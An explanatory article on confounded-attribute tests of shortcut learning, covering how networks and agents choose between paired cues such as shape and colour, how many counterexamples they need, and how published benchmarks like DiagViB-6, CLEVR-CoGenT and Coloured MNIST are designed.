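# Confounded-attribute tests of shortcut learning: how many counterexamples a model needs to separate shape from colour

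## What the test is and what it can show

A confounded-attribute test shows which of two properties of an object a machine-learning model relies on when either property alone would give the right answer throughout its training data. The researcher trains the model on examples in which the two properties always occur together, then tests it on examples that break this pairing. Adding such examples to the training data a few at a time shows how many the model needs before it relies on the property the researcher intended.

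Suppose a training set holds 500 images of a square and 500 of a circle. Every square is red, every circle is blue, and the label names the shape. A model can get all 1,000 labels right by checking either the object's outline or whether it is red. Both rules also score 100% on new images from the same source, because every square is still red and every circle is still blue. The usual check on a model, measuring its accuracy on a randomly held-back part of the data, therefore cannot show which rule it uses, however much data the researcher holds back. An image of a blue square can, because the shape rule labels it a square and the colour rule labels it a circle.

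| Image | Correct label | Answer of a shape rule | Answer of a colour rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red square | square | square | square |
| Blue circle | circle | circle | circle |
| Blue square | square | square | circle |
| Red circle | circle | circle | square |

Shape and colour are *attributes*, properties of an object that can vary independently. Two attributes are *confounded* when their values always, or nearly always, occur in fixed pairs in the training data. Shape is the *target attribute*, the one the designer wants the model to use. Colour is the *shortcut attribute*, which predicts the right label in training only because it is paired with shape.

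A *conflict test* contains only items on which the target and the shortcut give different answers, here blue squares and red circles. The shape rule scores 100% on it, the colour rule 0%, and guessing about 50%. If the test instead contained all four combinations in equal numbers, the colour rule would score 50%, and accuracy alone could not distinguish it from guessing.

A *counterexample* is a training example that breaks the pairing, such as a blue square with the label "square". Other names are non-confounding, bias-conflicting and minority examples. If the designer swaps 20 red squares for blue ones, the *counterexample count* is 20 and the *counterexample share* is 2%. The *threshold* is the smallest count or share at which the model meets a stated criterion on the conflict test, such as 90% correct. A threshold means little without its criterion, since the same model might need 30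 counterexamples to reach 75% and 300 to reach 95%.

### Confounded attributes are not confounders

In statistics, "confounder" has a different meaning. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, describe the traditional notion as a pre-exposure variable associated with both the exposure and the outcome. They reject this definition as inadequate because adjusting for some variables that fit it introduces bias. People usually think of a confounder as a common cause, often a hidden one. For example, if older people are more likely both to take a certain drug and to die, a careless analyst may blame the drug for the deaths.

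Machine-learning papers often use "confounder" for the shortcut itself, which can reverse the term's meaning. In *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), Steinmann, Divo and colleagues describe a model that should tell waterbirds from landbirds but relies on the background. Many papers would call the watery background the confounder. But if a bird's traits determine both where it lives and which group it belongs to, the confounder in the causal sense is those traits, which the model should be using. Steinmann, Divo and colleagues recommend calling the background a "shortcut" and using "confounder" only for the common cause.

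"Confounded" here describes the pairing of red with square, which the designer created on purpose and which has no hidden cause. The word has a similar meaning in the design of experiments. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)*, a page of the US standards institute's statistics handbook, defines confounding as losing the ability to estimate some effects separately. The analyst computes what looks like one effect but gets the sum of two.

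A little algebra shows that the same thing happens with the squares and circles. Write *s* = +1 for a square and −1 for a circle, and *c* = +1 for red and −1 for blue. Suppose a simple model computes the score *a·s* + *b·c* and answers "square" when the score is positive. In the training set *c* equals *s* on every image, so the score is (*a* + *b*)·*s* and only the sum of the weights matters. A pure shape rule (*a* = 1, *b* = 0) and a pure colour rule (*a* = 0, *b* = 1) fit identically, and so does every mixture whose weights add up to one. On a blue square the score is *a* − *b*, which is positive only if shape outweighs colour, so even one such image provides information that no number of red squares can.

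### Shortcut learning

The colour rule is a small example of a common failure. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) defines shortcuts as decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail under more demanding conditions. *Shortcut learning* is the process by which a model acquires such a rule. The survey groups rules by which data they work on. Some fit only the training data. Others also work on new data of the same kind, but only some of these keep working when the data change in ways that should not matter. Those that fail after such a change are shortcuts.

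Geirhos and colleagues' own demonstration closely resembles the example with squares and circles. They trained a three-layer network to tell stars from moons, with the stars always in the top right or bottom left of the image and the moons in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout. When the positions no longer matched the categories, it did no better than random guessing, because it had learned the objects' locations rather than their appearance. Counting white pixels would also have worked in training, since the moons were smaller. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network, the standard design for images, could not have used the location shortcut. The outcome of such a test therefore depends on the model's design as well as on the data.

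Whether a rule is a shortcut also depends on what the designer wants. Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation spurious when it links the answer to a feature that is irrelevant to the task *as intended*, and they say a model takes a shortcut when it bases its decisions on such a correlation. Even a perfect correlation can therefore be spurious. Renaming the two labels from "square" and "circle" to "red" and "blue" would make the colour rule correct without changing the images. A model that follows colour fits its training data but fails to guess the designer's intended rule, because the data don't indicate which rule that is.

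*Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) notes that the field still has no unified formal account of a shortcut feature. The paper counts a feature as relevant to the task only if it takes exactly as many distinct values as there are classes. Shape and colour both meet that condition here, with two values each for two labels, which is partly why the example is so clean.

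Real data are messier. Both surveys cite a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays, which Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) reported in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*. The researchers pooled scans from Mount Sinai Hospital, where 34.2% showed pneumonia, with scans from the US National Institutes of Health, where 1.2% did. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive scan above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect). Ranking the pooled scans by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on the pool reached 0.931 on new scans from the same two places and 0.815 on scans from Indiana. On scans from Mount Sinai only, where knowing the hospital doesn't help, it reached 0.805. Another network identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the scans from those two sites.

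The Indiana figure is based on only 39 pneumonia cases, and the drop could have had other causes. The researchers therefore varied the link between hospital and pneumonia deliberately. They drew groups of 20,000 patients, half from each of the two training hospitals, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how the cases were divided between the hospitals. When the rates were equal, the model did about as well in Indiana as at the training hospitals. When pneumonia was about ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, accuracy rose at the training hospitals, but the gain did not carry over to Indiana. This result is much stronger evidence for a shortcut than the original drop.

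Larger models still have this problem. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) collected 124 misleading patterns of this sort in questions about real images and tested 15 large vision-language models on them. Even the best models of the time often relied on the patterns.

### From children's words to neural networks

The idea of separating two attributes to see which one a learner follows comes from research on how children learn words. That research builds on a puzzle from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, in which a linguist hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean rabbit, animal, white thing or this particular rabbit, and one example doesn't settle which. Yet children learn words from very few examples.

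*Competition Between Object Topology and Surface Features* describes the name generalization task, which psychologists have used to study this question in children. An experimenter shows a child an unfamiliar object, gives it a made-up name, and sees which other objects the child calls by that name. Children tend to extend the name to objects of the same shape over those that match in colour, texture or size. The classic experiments on this *shape bias* date from 1988. The single named object confounds all its attributes, and the child's choice among the other objects is a conflict test.

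Ritter, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Cognitive Psychology for Deep Neural Networks*, applied the task to image networks. They used sets of three pictures, such as a silver tuning fork, a black tuning fork and a silver guitar capo, and recorded whether the network grouped the silver fork with the object of the same shape or the same colour. Hill, Clark and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents*, trained an agent in a simulated room to walk up to whatever a word named. The word "dax" always went with a black pencil, and neither black things nor pencils appeared in any other context. The agent then heard "dax" and had to choose between a blue pencil and a black fork.

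Hill and colleagues' version is closer to the red squares case because the pairing holds throughout training, not just for one object. Researchers can also do something with a model that psychologists could not do with children: retrain it from scratch many times on the same 1,000 images, with 0, 5, 20 or 100 blue squares among them.

### Preference, threshold and separate concepts

With no counterexamples in the training set, the test measures a preference. The data support shape and colour equally, so the model's response to a blue square must depend on something else: its architecture, its earlier training, or which attribute is easier to compute. Researchers call these leanings, taken together, the model's *inductive bias*. In *Tell me why! Explanations support learning relational and causal structure* (2021), agents learned to pick the odd object out of a set while colour, shape and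 texture were "perfectly confounded", and they favoured colour when the three no longer coincided. A score of 0% on the conflict test in this condition therefore shows that the model prefers colour, but not that it is unable to detect shape.

Counterexamples make the training data favour the shape rule, though perhaps only slightly. With 20 blue squares in place of 20 red ones, the shape rule gets all 1,000 training images right and the colour rule gets 980. A model that relies on colour can still get the other 20 right by memorising them, a behaviour that Steinmann and colleagues report in models with far more parameters than they need. The shape rule's higher accuracy doesn't determine how soon a given network will learn that rule, so the number of counterexamples needed to overturn a preference for colour has to be measured.

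A model can pass the conflict test without having learned shape as a separate attribute. A lookup table with four entries, one for each combination of shape and colour, scores 100%, but it contains nothing that represents "square" in general and has no entry for a green square. A model may also represent shape and colour separately and still fail, because the step that picks the label gives colour too much weight.

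A *disentangled representation* is an internal encoding in which each attribute can be read, and changed, without affecting the others. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) makes this precise in terms of changes to the world. A network turns an image into a long list of numbers, and the list is disentangled if it splits into independent parts such that recolouring the object alters only the colour part and moving it alters only the position parts. Other researchers define the term by a set of desirable properties, such as each part capturing at most one attribute, and no definition is generally accepted.

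Confounded data are poorly suited to checking whether a model has separated shape from colour. Almudévar and Ortega (2024), in *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation*, point out that when attributes are correlated, even a perfect encoding of one carries information about the other. An encoding of banana shape, for example, is also good evidence of yellow. They instead require that the part of the encoding for shape give no *further* information about colour once the shape is known, or I(Z; colour | shape) = 0, where Z is that part of the encoding and I measures shared information. This condition is sensible for bananas, which are sometimes green. But if every square is red and every circle is blue, shape fixes colour completely, so the condition holds for every possible encoding, including one that records only colour. A *probe*, a simple classifier that a researcher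 trains on the model's internal activations to see whether an attribute can be read from them, has the same problem if it sees only red squares and blue circles, because it may appear to detect shape while using colour. The check therefore also needs data that break the pairing, such as blue squares or red circles.

Finding an attribute with a probe does not show that the classifier relies on the encoding the probe found. Lovering and Pavlick (2022), in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, tested five image models on artificial categories that combined a shape, a layout and an edge style. Probes could find each attribute inside the models, and the researchers could delete one attribute from the encoding while leaving the others largely readable. But when they deleted layout, for example, the classifier that named the categories could still tell layouts apart far better than chance,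 so it was evidently using some other trace of the attribute. Further rounds of deletion did not solve this, because they also damaged the attributes that were meant to survive. The method removes only information that a linear classifier can use, so the result may still reflect a limitation of the method.

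## Building the training and test sets

With two shapes and two colours, each item in a conflict test has only one possible wrong answer. If a model calls a blue square a "circle", the designer can't tell whether it followed the colour or misread the outline.

With four values per attribute, errors that follow colour can be distinguished from other errors. Suppose squares are red, circles blue, triangles green and stars yellow in training. The training images then fill only the four diagonal cells of a 16-cell grid of shapes and colours. A blue star in the test set has three possible wrong answers, and only "circle" matches its colour. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks*, used a grid of this size with textures in place of colours, and counted how often a network gave the answer that matched the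 texture. When texture strongly predicted shape in training, a small convolutional network classified 5.6% of the items with conflicting shape and texture correctly and gave the answer that matched the texture on 87.9%. The remaining 6.5% were other errors.

More values also lower the score from guessing, here from 50% to 25%, and change what a given amount of pairing means. A colour that matches the shape in half the training images is useless with two shapes but a strong clue with ten. The dataset in *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), for example, has ten classes of object and a cue that matches the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of images, where random assignment would give 10%. Park and colleagues put such designs on one scale by computing how many bits of information the shortcut carries about the label:

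I = log₂ K + p · log₂ p + (1 − p) · log₂((1 − p)/(K − 1))

Here *K* is the number of values and *p* is the share of images in which the shortcut matches the label. The mismatches are spread evenly over the other values. With four values, colour gives 2 bits of information about the label when the pairing is perfect and 0 when it is random. If 20 of 1,000 images break the pairing, colour still gives 1.83 bits.

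Using more values requires a bigger test set, because *K* values leave *K*(*K* − 1) unpaired cells to cover. That is 12 cells for four values and 90 for ten.

### Counting the counterexamples

Suppose the training set holds 1,000 images, 250 of each shape, and the designer wants 20 counterexamples. All 20 can go into one empty cell, as blue squares in place of red ones. They can also go into all twelve empty cells, one or two in each:

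| | Red | Blue | Green | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 245 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Circle | 2 | 245 | 1 | 2 |
| Triangle | 2 | 2 | 245 | 1 |
| Star | 1 | 2 | 2 | 245 |

Both layouts have 20 counterexamples, a 2% share, but the blue squares add one new combination of colour and shape, while the spread layout adds twelve. With only blue squares added, red, green and yellow still predict the shape perfectly, so a model can get every training image right by following colour and checking the outline only when the object is blue. With all twelve combinations added, no colour predicts the shape perfectly. The blue squares also leave eleven unseen combinations for testing, while the spread layout leaves none.

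The same share of counterexamples gives different counts in training sets of different sizes. *CosFairNet* (2024) lists counts for 55,000 images of handwritten digits, each digit with its own colour. A nominal share of 0.5% comes to 249 counterexamples, 1% to 491, 2% to 986 and 5% to 2,449. All four counts fall about a tenth short of the nominal share, which would happen if the designers recoloured images at random from the ten colours, so that one in ten got its old colour back. The share determines how much training accuracy a colour rule loses, while the count determines how many exceptions a model would have to memorise to keep that rule. A few papers give both, including *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025), which reports 500 to 2,000 counterexamples in each of two groups, or 10% to 40% of the training set. A threshold is hard to compare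 with others unless the designer states the count, the share and the number of new combinations of shape and colour.

### Perfect or partial pairing, and which attribute is the target

Perfect pairing gives the cleanest starting point because the labels fit both attributes equally well. Partial pairing is closer to real data, but it also gives the model evidence about which attribute to use. In *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in a Target Domain by Generalizing Basic Visual Factors*, Saranrittichai, Mummadi and colleagues built a network with separate internal slots for shape, colour, texture and other attributes. Under perfect pairing, they had to specify by hand which slot should decide the type of object. Once each type appeared in at least two colours, the network could learn the link itself.

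While shape and colour are perfectly paired, the training task is the same whichever attribute is the target, because only the names of the labels change. A network that follows colour scores 0% on the conflict test when shape is the target and 100% when colour is. Counterexamples make the two training tasks different, because a blue square is labelled "square" in one and "blue" in the other. The designer can then test whether a model needs more counterexamples to learn shape than to learn colour. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) includes a target swap of this sort on coloured digits. It also reports results for networks that received only greyscale digits or only the colour, which gives a reference score for each attribute alone.

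### Kinds of test set

On the four-by-four grid, the standard test sets give these scores:

| Test set | Shape rule | Colour rule | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 4 paired cells | 100% | 100% | 25% |
| All 16 cells equally | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| The 12 unpaired cells | 100% | 0% | 25% |

A test spread evenly over all 16 cells is easy to make because the designer only has to assign colours at random. But in a quarter of its items, the paired ones, shape and colour indicate the same answer, which inflates the score of a model that follows colour. If a model gets every paired item right and scores *A* on the even test, its score on the twelve unpaired cells is (4*A* − 1)/3, so 70% on the even test corresponds to 60% on the unpaired cells.

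Some studies vary the pairing in the test set instead. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) paired two binary attributes in 95% of training images, then tested on three sets, one with the original pairing, one with no pairing and one with the pairing inverted. A model that used only the shortcut would score 95% on the first set, 50% on the second and, if the inverted set mirrors the training proportions, 5% on the third. A model that used only the target attribute would score the same on all three.

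A *minimal pair* is two images that differ in one attribute, such as a red square and a blue square of the same size in the same place. The tester compares the model's two answers instead of marking each one right or wrong. If the answer changes, colour caused the change, because nothing else differs. A pair can also reveal a weaker influence that accuracy misses, such as a fall in confidence in "square" from 99% to 70%. The images are easy to generate by computer. *Symbolic Disentangled Representations for Images* (Korchemnyi, Kovalev and Panov, 2024) uses pairs of objects that match in all but one property, but for training a model rather than testing one.

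Another option is to remove an attribute. Park and colleagues laid textures over photographs and trained simple classifiers on top of fixed pretrained networks. When texture and object were perfectly paired in training, the classifiers got 11.4% of conflict items right, but 35.6% right when the texture was removed. The classifiers were therefore picking up some information about the object, which the misleading texture overrode.

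Finally, the designer must choose between re-pairing familiar values and introducing new ones. A blue square re-pairs a colour that the model knows from circles, while a purple square introduces a colour it has never seen. In a bachelor's thesis, *When Do Deep Ensembles Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Hidayat (2026) compared the two using handwritten digits on photographic backgrounds. In training, each digit had its own small set of backgrounds. With four backgrounds per digit, eight small networks that pooled their predictions scored 42.1% when familiar backgrounds moved to other digits and 67.6% on backgrounds they had never seen, probably because a familiar background points to a particular wrong digit and a new one does not. Re-pairing is the better test of which attribute the model relies on, because new values mostly test whether the model can manage without its shortcut,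 and also whether unfamiliar input disrupts it.

Even a re-paired test can include items whose attributes don't conflict. With eight backgrounds per digit, Hidayat's networks named the correct digit on 88.4% of the shuffled items and the digit associated with the background on 16.3%. These add up to 104.7%, so the background must still have matched the digit on some items.

### Four published designs

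The best-known benchmarks differ on nearly all of these choices.

| Benchmark | Pairing in training | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiagViB-6 (2021) | Any two of six attributes, perfect or relaxed | 43,740 | 10,000 with missing or rare combinations |
| CLEVR-CoGenT (2016) | Cubes and cylinders each limited to four of eight colours | 70,000 | 15,000 with the colours swapped |
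| CLEVR-Hans3 (2021) | Perfect in two of three classes | 9,000 | 2,250 with the paired attribute at random |
| CLEVR-Hans7 (2021) | Perfect in four of seven classes | 21,000 | 5,250, as in Hans3 |
| Coloured MNIST, two-colour version (2019) | Colour matches a noisy label in 80% or 90% of images | 60,000 | 10,000 with the pairing reversed |

*DiagViB-6* (Eulig, Saranrittichai and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to the grid. Its images each show a single handwritten digit whose position, hue, lightness, size, shape and texture can be set separately. In each experiment the model predicts one attribute while another serves as the shortcut, which gives 30 ordered pairs. Each attribute takes three values, so each pair has nine cells and guessing scores 33%. The basic training set contains only three paired combinations. Counterexamples can be added as whole new combinations or as a small share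 of images spread across all six remaining cells. The table shows the paper's results for ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained from scratch. Each figure is an average over the five possible shortcuts.

| Training set | Shape | Hue | Size | Texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No pairing | 100% | 100% | 99% | 62% |
| Perfect pairing | 41% | 74% | 33% | 2% |
| One new combination | 51% | 83% | 47% | 8% |
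| Three new combinations | 76% | 95% | 62% | 19% |
| 5% of images break the pairing | 99% | 100% | 93% | 39% |

The averages don't show how much the results varied by shortcut. Under perfect pairing, the network named the shape correctly almost every time when texture was the shortcut, but scored 0% when hue was. With 5% counterexamples, its score with the hue shortcut rose to 98%.

Scattered exceptions and whole new combinations are tested differently, so the better result for scattered exceptions does not show that they are more effective. After adding new combinations, Eulig and colleagues test on combinations that the model has never seen. After adding scattered exceptions, they test on combinations that it has seen, though rarely. The exceptions are also numerous, since 5% of this training set is about 2,190 images. A mixed design, in which two shapes appear in two hues each while the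 third keeps one hue of its own, is more informative. Varying the hues of the first two shapes did almost nothing for the third. The gain for shape, averaged over the possible shortcuts, was 2 percentage points with a standard deviation of 5.

CLEVR-CoGenT consists of questions about whole scenes. For *CLEVR*, Johnson, Fei-Fei and colleagues (2016) rendered scenes of three to ten cubes, cylinders and spheres in eight colours. In the CoGenT version, they made every training cube grey, blue, brown or yellow and every training cylinder red, green, purple or cyan, then swapped the two palettes at test time. Spheres came in all eight colours in both sets, as a control. The question determines the target, so for "What colour is the cylinder?" the target is colour and the shortcut is shape. On colour questions about cubes and cylinders, the accuracy of the best model of 2016 fell from 85% to 51%,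 but it did about as well as before on spheres. The palettes share no colours, so a model that always answered from the old palette would have scored 0%, which means this one was using the visible colour about half the time. On questions about material, which was never tied to shape, its accuracy fell only from 90% to 81%.

Models from 2018 did better overall but still lost accuracy when the palettes were swapped. *Transparency by Design* (2018) reports 98.8% with the original palettes and 75.4% with the swapped ones, and *Interpretable Visual Question Answering by Reasoning on Dependency Trees* (2018) reports 97.35% and 83.50%. Further training on the swapped palettes brought the *Transparency by Design* model to 96.3% on them. That model's attention maps help to locate the fault. Its map for cubes missed a cyan cube and partly marked a brown cylinder, while its map for brown objects marked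 them whatever their shape. These results are at least eight years old and are weak evidence about current models.

In *Right for the Right Concept*, Stammer, Schramowski and Kersting (2021) built CLEVR-Hans from the same kind of scene, but gave each whole image a class label. In the three-class version, one class contains a large cube and a large cylinder, and the cube is always grey in training. Another contains a small sphere and a small metal cube, and the sphere is always metal in training. The third class has no shortcut. A convolutional network scored 99.6% on held-back images with the same pairings and 70.3% on the test set, averaged over five runs. In the seven-class version, the corresponding scores were 96.1% and 84.5%.

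The 70.3% accuracy understates the failure because it includes classes that the network mostly got right. Stammer and colleagues found that the grey cube caused most of the errors and the metal sphere hardly any. If the network got the other two classes entirely right, its accuracy on the grey-cube class would be only 11%. A model that recognised the class only when the cube was grey would score about the same, since the test colours are random and roughly one cube in eight is still grey.

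Several datasets are called Coloured MNIST, all made by colouring the MNIST collection of handwritten digits. In *Learning Not to Learn*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2018) gave each of the ten digits its own average colour and drew the exact shade of each image at random around it. They weakened the pairing by widening the spread of shades rather than by adding counterexamples. At test time, each image got one of the ten average colours at random. *CosFairNet* has a version with exact counterexample counts, which also uses ten colours but gives a fixed share of images the wrong one. Stammer and colleagues report that a simple network scored 100% in training and 23% at test on a ten-colour version whose test colours are "shuffled or inverted". If the colours were inverted, every test image conflicts with the training pairing, and 23% is the score on conflicting images. If they were shuffled at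 random, a tenth of the images keep their old colours, and the score on the conflicting images would be about 14%.

The two-colour version, from *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), instead makes colour more predictive than shape during training. It labels each digit by whether it is below five, flips a random 25% of the labels, and then colours each digit red or green to match the resulting label, with some errors. *Invariant Risk Minimization Games* (2020) uses two training sets of 30,000 images each, with the wrong colour in 20% of one and 10% of the other, and a test set with the wrong colour in 90% of images. A model that identifies every digit by shape therefore scores 75% on all three sets, while a model that uses only colour scores 80% and 90% in training and 10% at test.

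Here a model that follows colour is right to do so on its training data, because colour is the better predictor. The evidence for the digit comes from comparing the two training sets, since the digit is equally reliable in both and colour is not. This design suits the original paper's purpose of finding rules that hold across several datasets, but it doesn't suit the measurement of a threshold. On average 15% of the training images have the "wrong" colour, yet adding more images in the same proportions would only confirm the colour rule. *Shortcut Invariance* (2025) still uses the design, with a single training set in which colour is right 90% of the time.

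### Design faults and how they show

The most common fault is that one attribute is much easier to see than the other. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a two-layer network could fit the colour labels in a coloured-digit dataset more readily than the digit labels. Designers can detect this fault by training the same model on each attribute without any pairing. Under those conditions, ResNet-18 reached only 62% on texture in DiagViB-6, so its 2% under perfect pairing is partly due to texture being hard to learn. Two of the other models scored 34% on texture without pairing, barely above guessing, so testing whether they prefer texture to another attribute is meaningless. One remedy is to vary the visibility of the shortcut. Park and colleagues repeated their experiment with photographs at four strengths of texture, from 15% to 50%, and the order of the conditions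 stayed the same for the fixed pretrained networks. Designers may want an easy shortcut, since many real ones are easy, but they should report how easy it is.

A second cue in the data is harder to notice. Kim and colleagues trained networks on bright dogs and dark cats, then tested them on dark dogs and bright cats. Converting the pictures to greyscale should have removed a colour shortcut, but accuracy rose only from 75.0% to 83.7%, compared with 90.3% using their own training method. This is probably because they had sorted the animals by brightness, which greyscale preserves. Squares and circles can present a similar problem. A square as wide as a circle covers 27% more area, so a network could pass the conflict test by counting coloured pixels without detecting any outline. A hidden cue is suggested if removing the known shortcut doesn't restore accuracy, or if a model that passes the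 test fails once the sizes vary.

Test colours can also cause problems if they are absent from training or too similar to each other. If a model fails on purple squares and purple never appeared in training, the designer can't tell whether it was following colour or failed because the input was unfamiliar. Comparing purple squares with blue ones reveals this problem, and using only colours that appear somewhere in training avoids it. When two classes have similar colours, showing one in the other's colour creates little conflict between colour and shape. Kim and colleagues gave the digit 1 teal and the digit 3 a very similar blue, and their baseline network made similar confusions on test images in either colour.

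The last fault is using too few random seeds, which set a network's starting weights and the order of its training data. Saranrittichai and colleagues trained their network, which has separate slots, on recoloured photographs of fruit. Depending on the seed, it identified the fruit by shape or by texture, both of which were valid cues. A single run would have shown only one of these outcomes. Averages can also hide differences between runs. Eulig and colleagues report that a larger network, ResNet-50, averaged 97% at naming position with 5% counterexamples, and 87% for the worst shortcut in each draw of attribute values. One run at chance and 24 perfect ones would give exactly these figures. Eulig and colleagues varied the attribute values but kept the starting weights fixed, so their error bars leave out the effect of the seed. Hidayat varied both, using five datasets and four sets of starting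 weights for each. Even with these 20 runs per point, the 95% confidence interval for the benefit of pooling eight networks ran from 8.4 to 26.8 percentage points, around an estimate of 17.1.

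## Reading the result when there are no counterexamples

The first run of a confounded-attribute test pairs each shape with one colour, with no counterexamples, and is the baseline for every later run. Because the shape rule and the colour rule both fit the training data, a network that labels a blue square a "circle" is showing a preference for colour rather than making an error.

*Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021) describes the situation in terms of a network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Some settings of the weights make the network classify by colour, and others by shape. Training only reduces the error, and both kinds of setting have zero error on perfectly paired data, so training can end at either. Which one it reaches depends on the starting weights, the training method and how common each kind of setting is.

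The designer trains the same network many times with different seeds, gives each trained network the conflict test, and records how often its answers match the shape, the colour or neither. The write-up should give the full distribution across networks, because an average of 50% shape matches could mean that every network follows shape about half the time, or that half the networks follow shape and half follow colour.

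The number of runs limits how rare a behaviour the designer can detect. If one network in ten follows shape, there is a 35% chance that none will do so in ten runs, and the designer needs 29 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The training settings also belong in the write-up. On coloured digits with 90% pairing, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* found that training on smaller batches of images made the network rely less on colour, while adding random noise to the images made it rely more on colour.

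### What image networks choose

Scimeca and colleagues used small pictures of simple objects on a black background. Colour, scale, shape and orientation had three values each and were perfectly correlated in training. The test set contained every combination, and the researchers scored each network four times, each time treating a different attribute as the right answer.

The researchers trained three designs (a plain feed-forward network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer) ten times each from different starting weights. All three scored close to 100% for colour, with little variation between runs. The ResNet also learned a little about scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When the researchers left colour out of the pairing, scale became the dominant cue. Removing a colour shortcut may therefore produce a network that relies on scale rather than shape.

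Photographs of faces gave a less extreme result. With ethnicity, gender and age paired, the networks favoured ethnicity, then gender, then age. None of the three accounted for the networks' perfect accuracy on paired images, so the networks were probably also using an unlabelled feature. Answers that match none of the paired attributes can be a sign of this.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, found a similar order by probing the networks' layers. They trained AlexNet, an early image network, and the larger ResNet-50 on objects with seven shapes, seven colours and seven textures. When shape and colour were perfectly paired, a probe could read colour from AlexNet almost perfectly but shape much less well. In some layers, shape was harder to read than before training. When shape and texture were paired, shape was easier to read than texture. Probes do not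 show which attribute a network relies on, but Eulig and colleagues' accuracy scores for perfect pairing fit the same order, with networks favouring hue over shape and shape over texture.

Networks can also follow texture instead of shape. Park and colleagues trained two convolutional networks from scratch on photographs with a texture laid over the whole image. With object and texture perfectly paired in training, both networks followed the texture on every conflict item. The network's design can matter too. After training on handwritten digits whose stroke textures were perfectly paired with the digits, a small convolutional network got 3.2% of conflict items right, while a small network built on attention, the mechanism behind transformers, got 48.0%.

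### Agents that learn words

Hill and colleagues trained an agent on the word "dax", which always went with a black pencil. The agent also learned unambiguous words: shape words that applied to objects of any colour, and colour words that applied to objects of any shape. By changing how many words of each kind the agent learned, the researchers could change its experience while still always pairing "dax" with a black pencil.

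Each choice scored +10 for the object of the same shape (such as a blue pencil) and −10 for the object of the same colour (such as a black fork), and the scores were averaged over 1,000 test episodes. An agent that learned eight colour words and no shape words strongly favoured colour, and one that learned eight of each still favoured colour. Only an agent that learned 20 shape words and no colour words developed a clear preference for shape.

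Hill and colleagues suggest that the agent favoured colour in the balanced condition because it receives colour directly, as the red, green and blue values of each pixel, but has to work out shape. They also argue that the shape bias Ritter and colleagues found in image networks came from the training data, which had many categories defined by shape and few defined by colour.

The experiment shows that other training can reverse the preference, but not which part of that training reversed it, because the last condition both added shape words and removed colour words. The researchers also report only the best five of 16 runs with different training settings, so the results describe agents that learned well rather than typical ones.

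### The yellow line and the yellow gem

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave a maze-running agent a similar choice. The agent learned by trial and reward to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in the maze. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line instead. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding cases where it had to cross the red line to get there.

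*Goal misgeneralization* is when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue a goal the designer did not intend. Langosco and colleagues apply the term here only if the designer wanted the agent to collect lines. The reward during training was correct, but it fit the goal of seeking yellow things equally well.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found a flaw in this test. The test shrank each maze image from 512 to 64 pixels across before the agent saw it. In a sample of 100 mazes, this made the line invisible about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time, so the agent often had only the gem to choose. The gem was also a slightly different yellow from the training line, and the red line had a few yellow pixels on it.

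They built a simpler version with small mazes, no dead ends, pure colours and objects that stayed visible in the shrunken image. This cut training time on a graphics processor from 40 hours to 40 minutes. They trained over 1,000 agents. Most set-ups had 100 agents that differed only in their seed, which set both the starting weights and the training mazes. They tested every agent on the same 1,000 mazes.

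The researchers measured skill separately from preference by counting the steps an agent took to reach an object. A trained agent took about four steps and one moving at random took 96, so a high count showed that an agent was lost. Agents heading for a yellow line stepped on an invisible object by accident about 20% of the time, so the researchers counted choosing an object 80% of the time as a full preference.

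Given a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, most agents strongly preferred the gem, as in the original study, though several had no preference. When the line was green, many of the same agents chose the line, while others still chose the gem. When it was blue, some agents lost much of their ability to reach either object. A designer who had tested only the red line would have concluded that these agents follow colour.

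The explanation that Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose starts from how a computer stores colour. Each image has three channels, which hold the amounts of red, green and blue at each pixel, and yellow is red plus green. On a black background, the objects appear in these channels:

| Object | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | visible | visible | invisible |
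| Yellow gem | visible | visible | invisible |
| Red line | visible | invisible | invisible |
| Green line | invisible | visible | invisible |
| Blue line | invisible | invisible | visible |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line through the red channel, the green channel or both, and the reward favours none of these. An agent that uses only the green channel cannot see a red line, so it goes to the yellow gem. It then appears to prefer yellow partly because it cannot see red.

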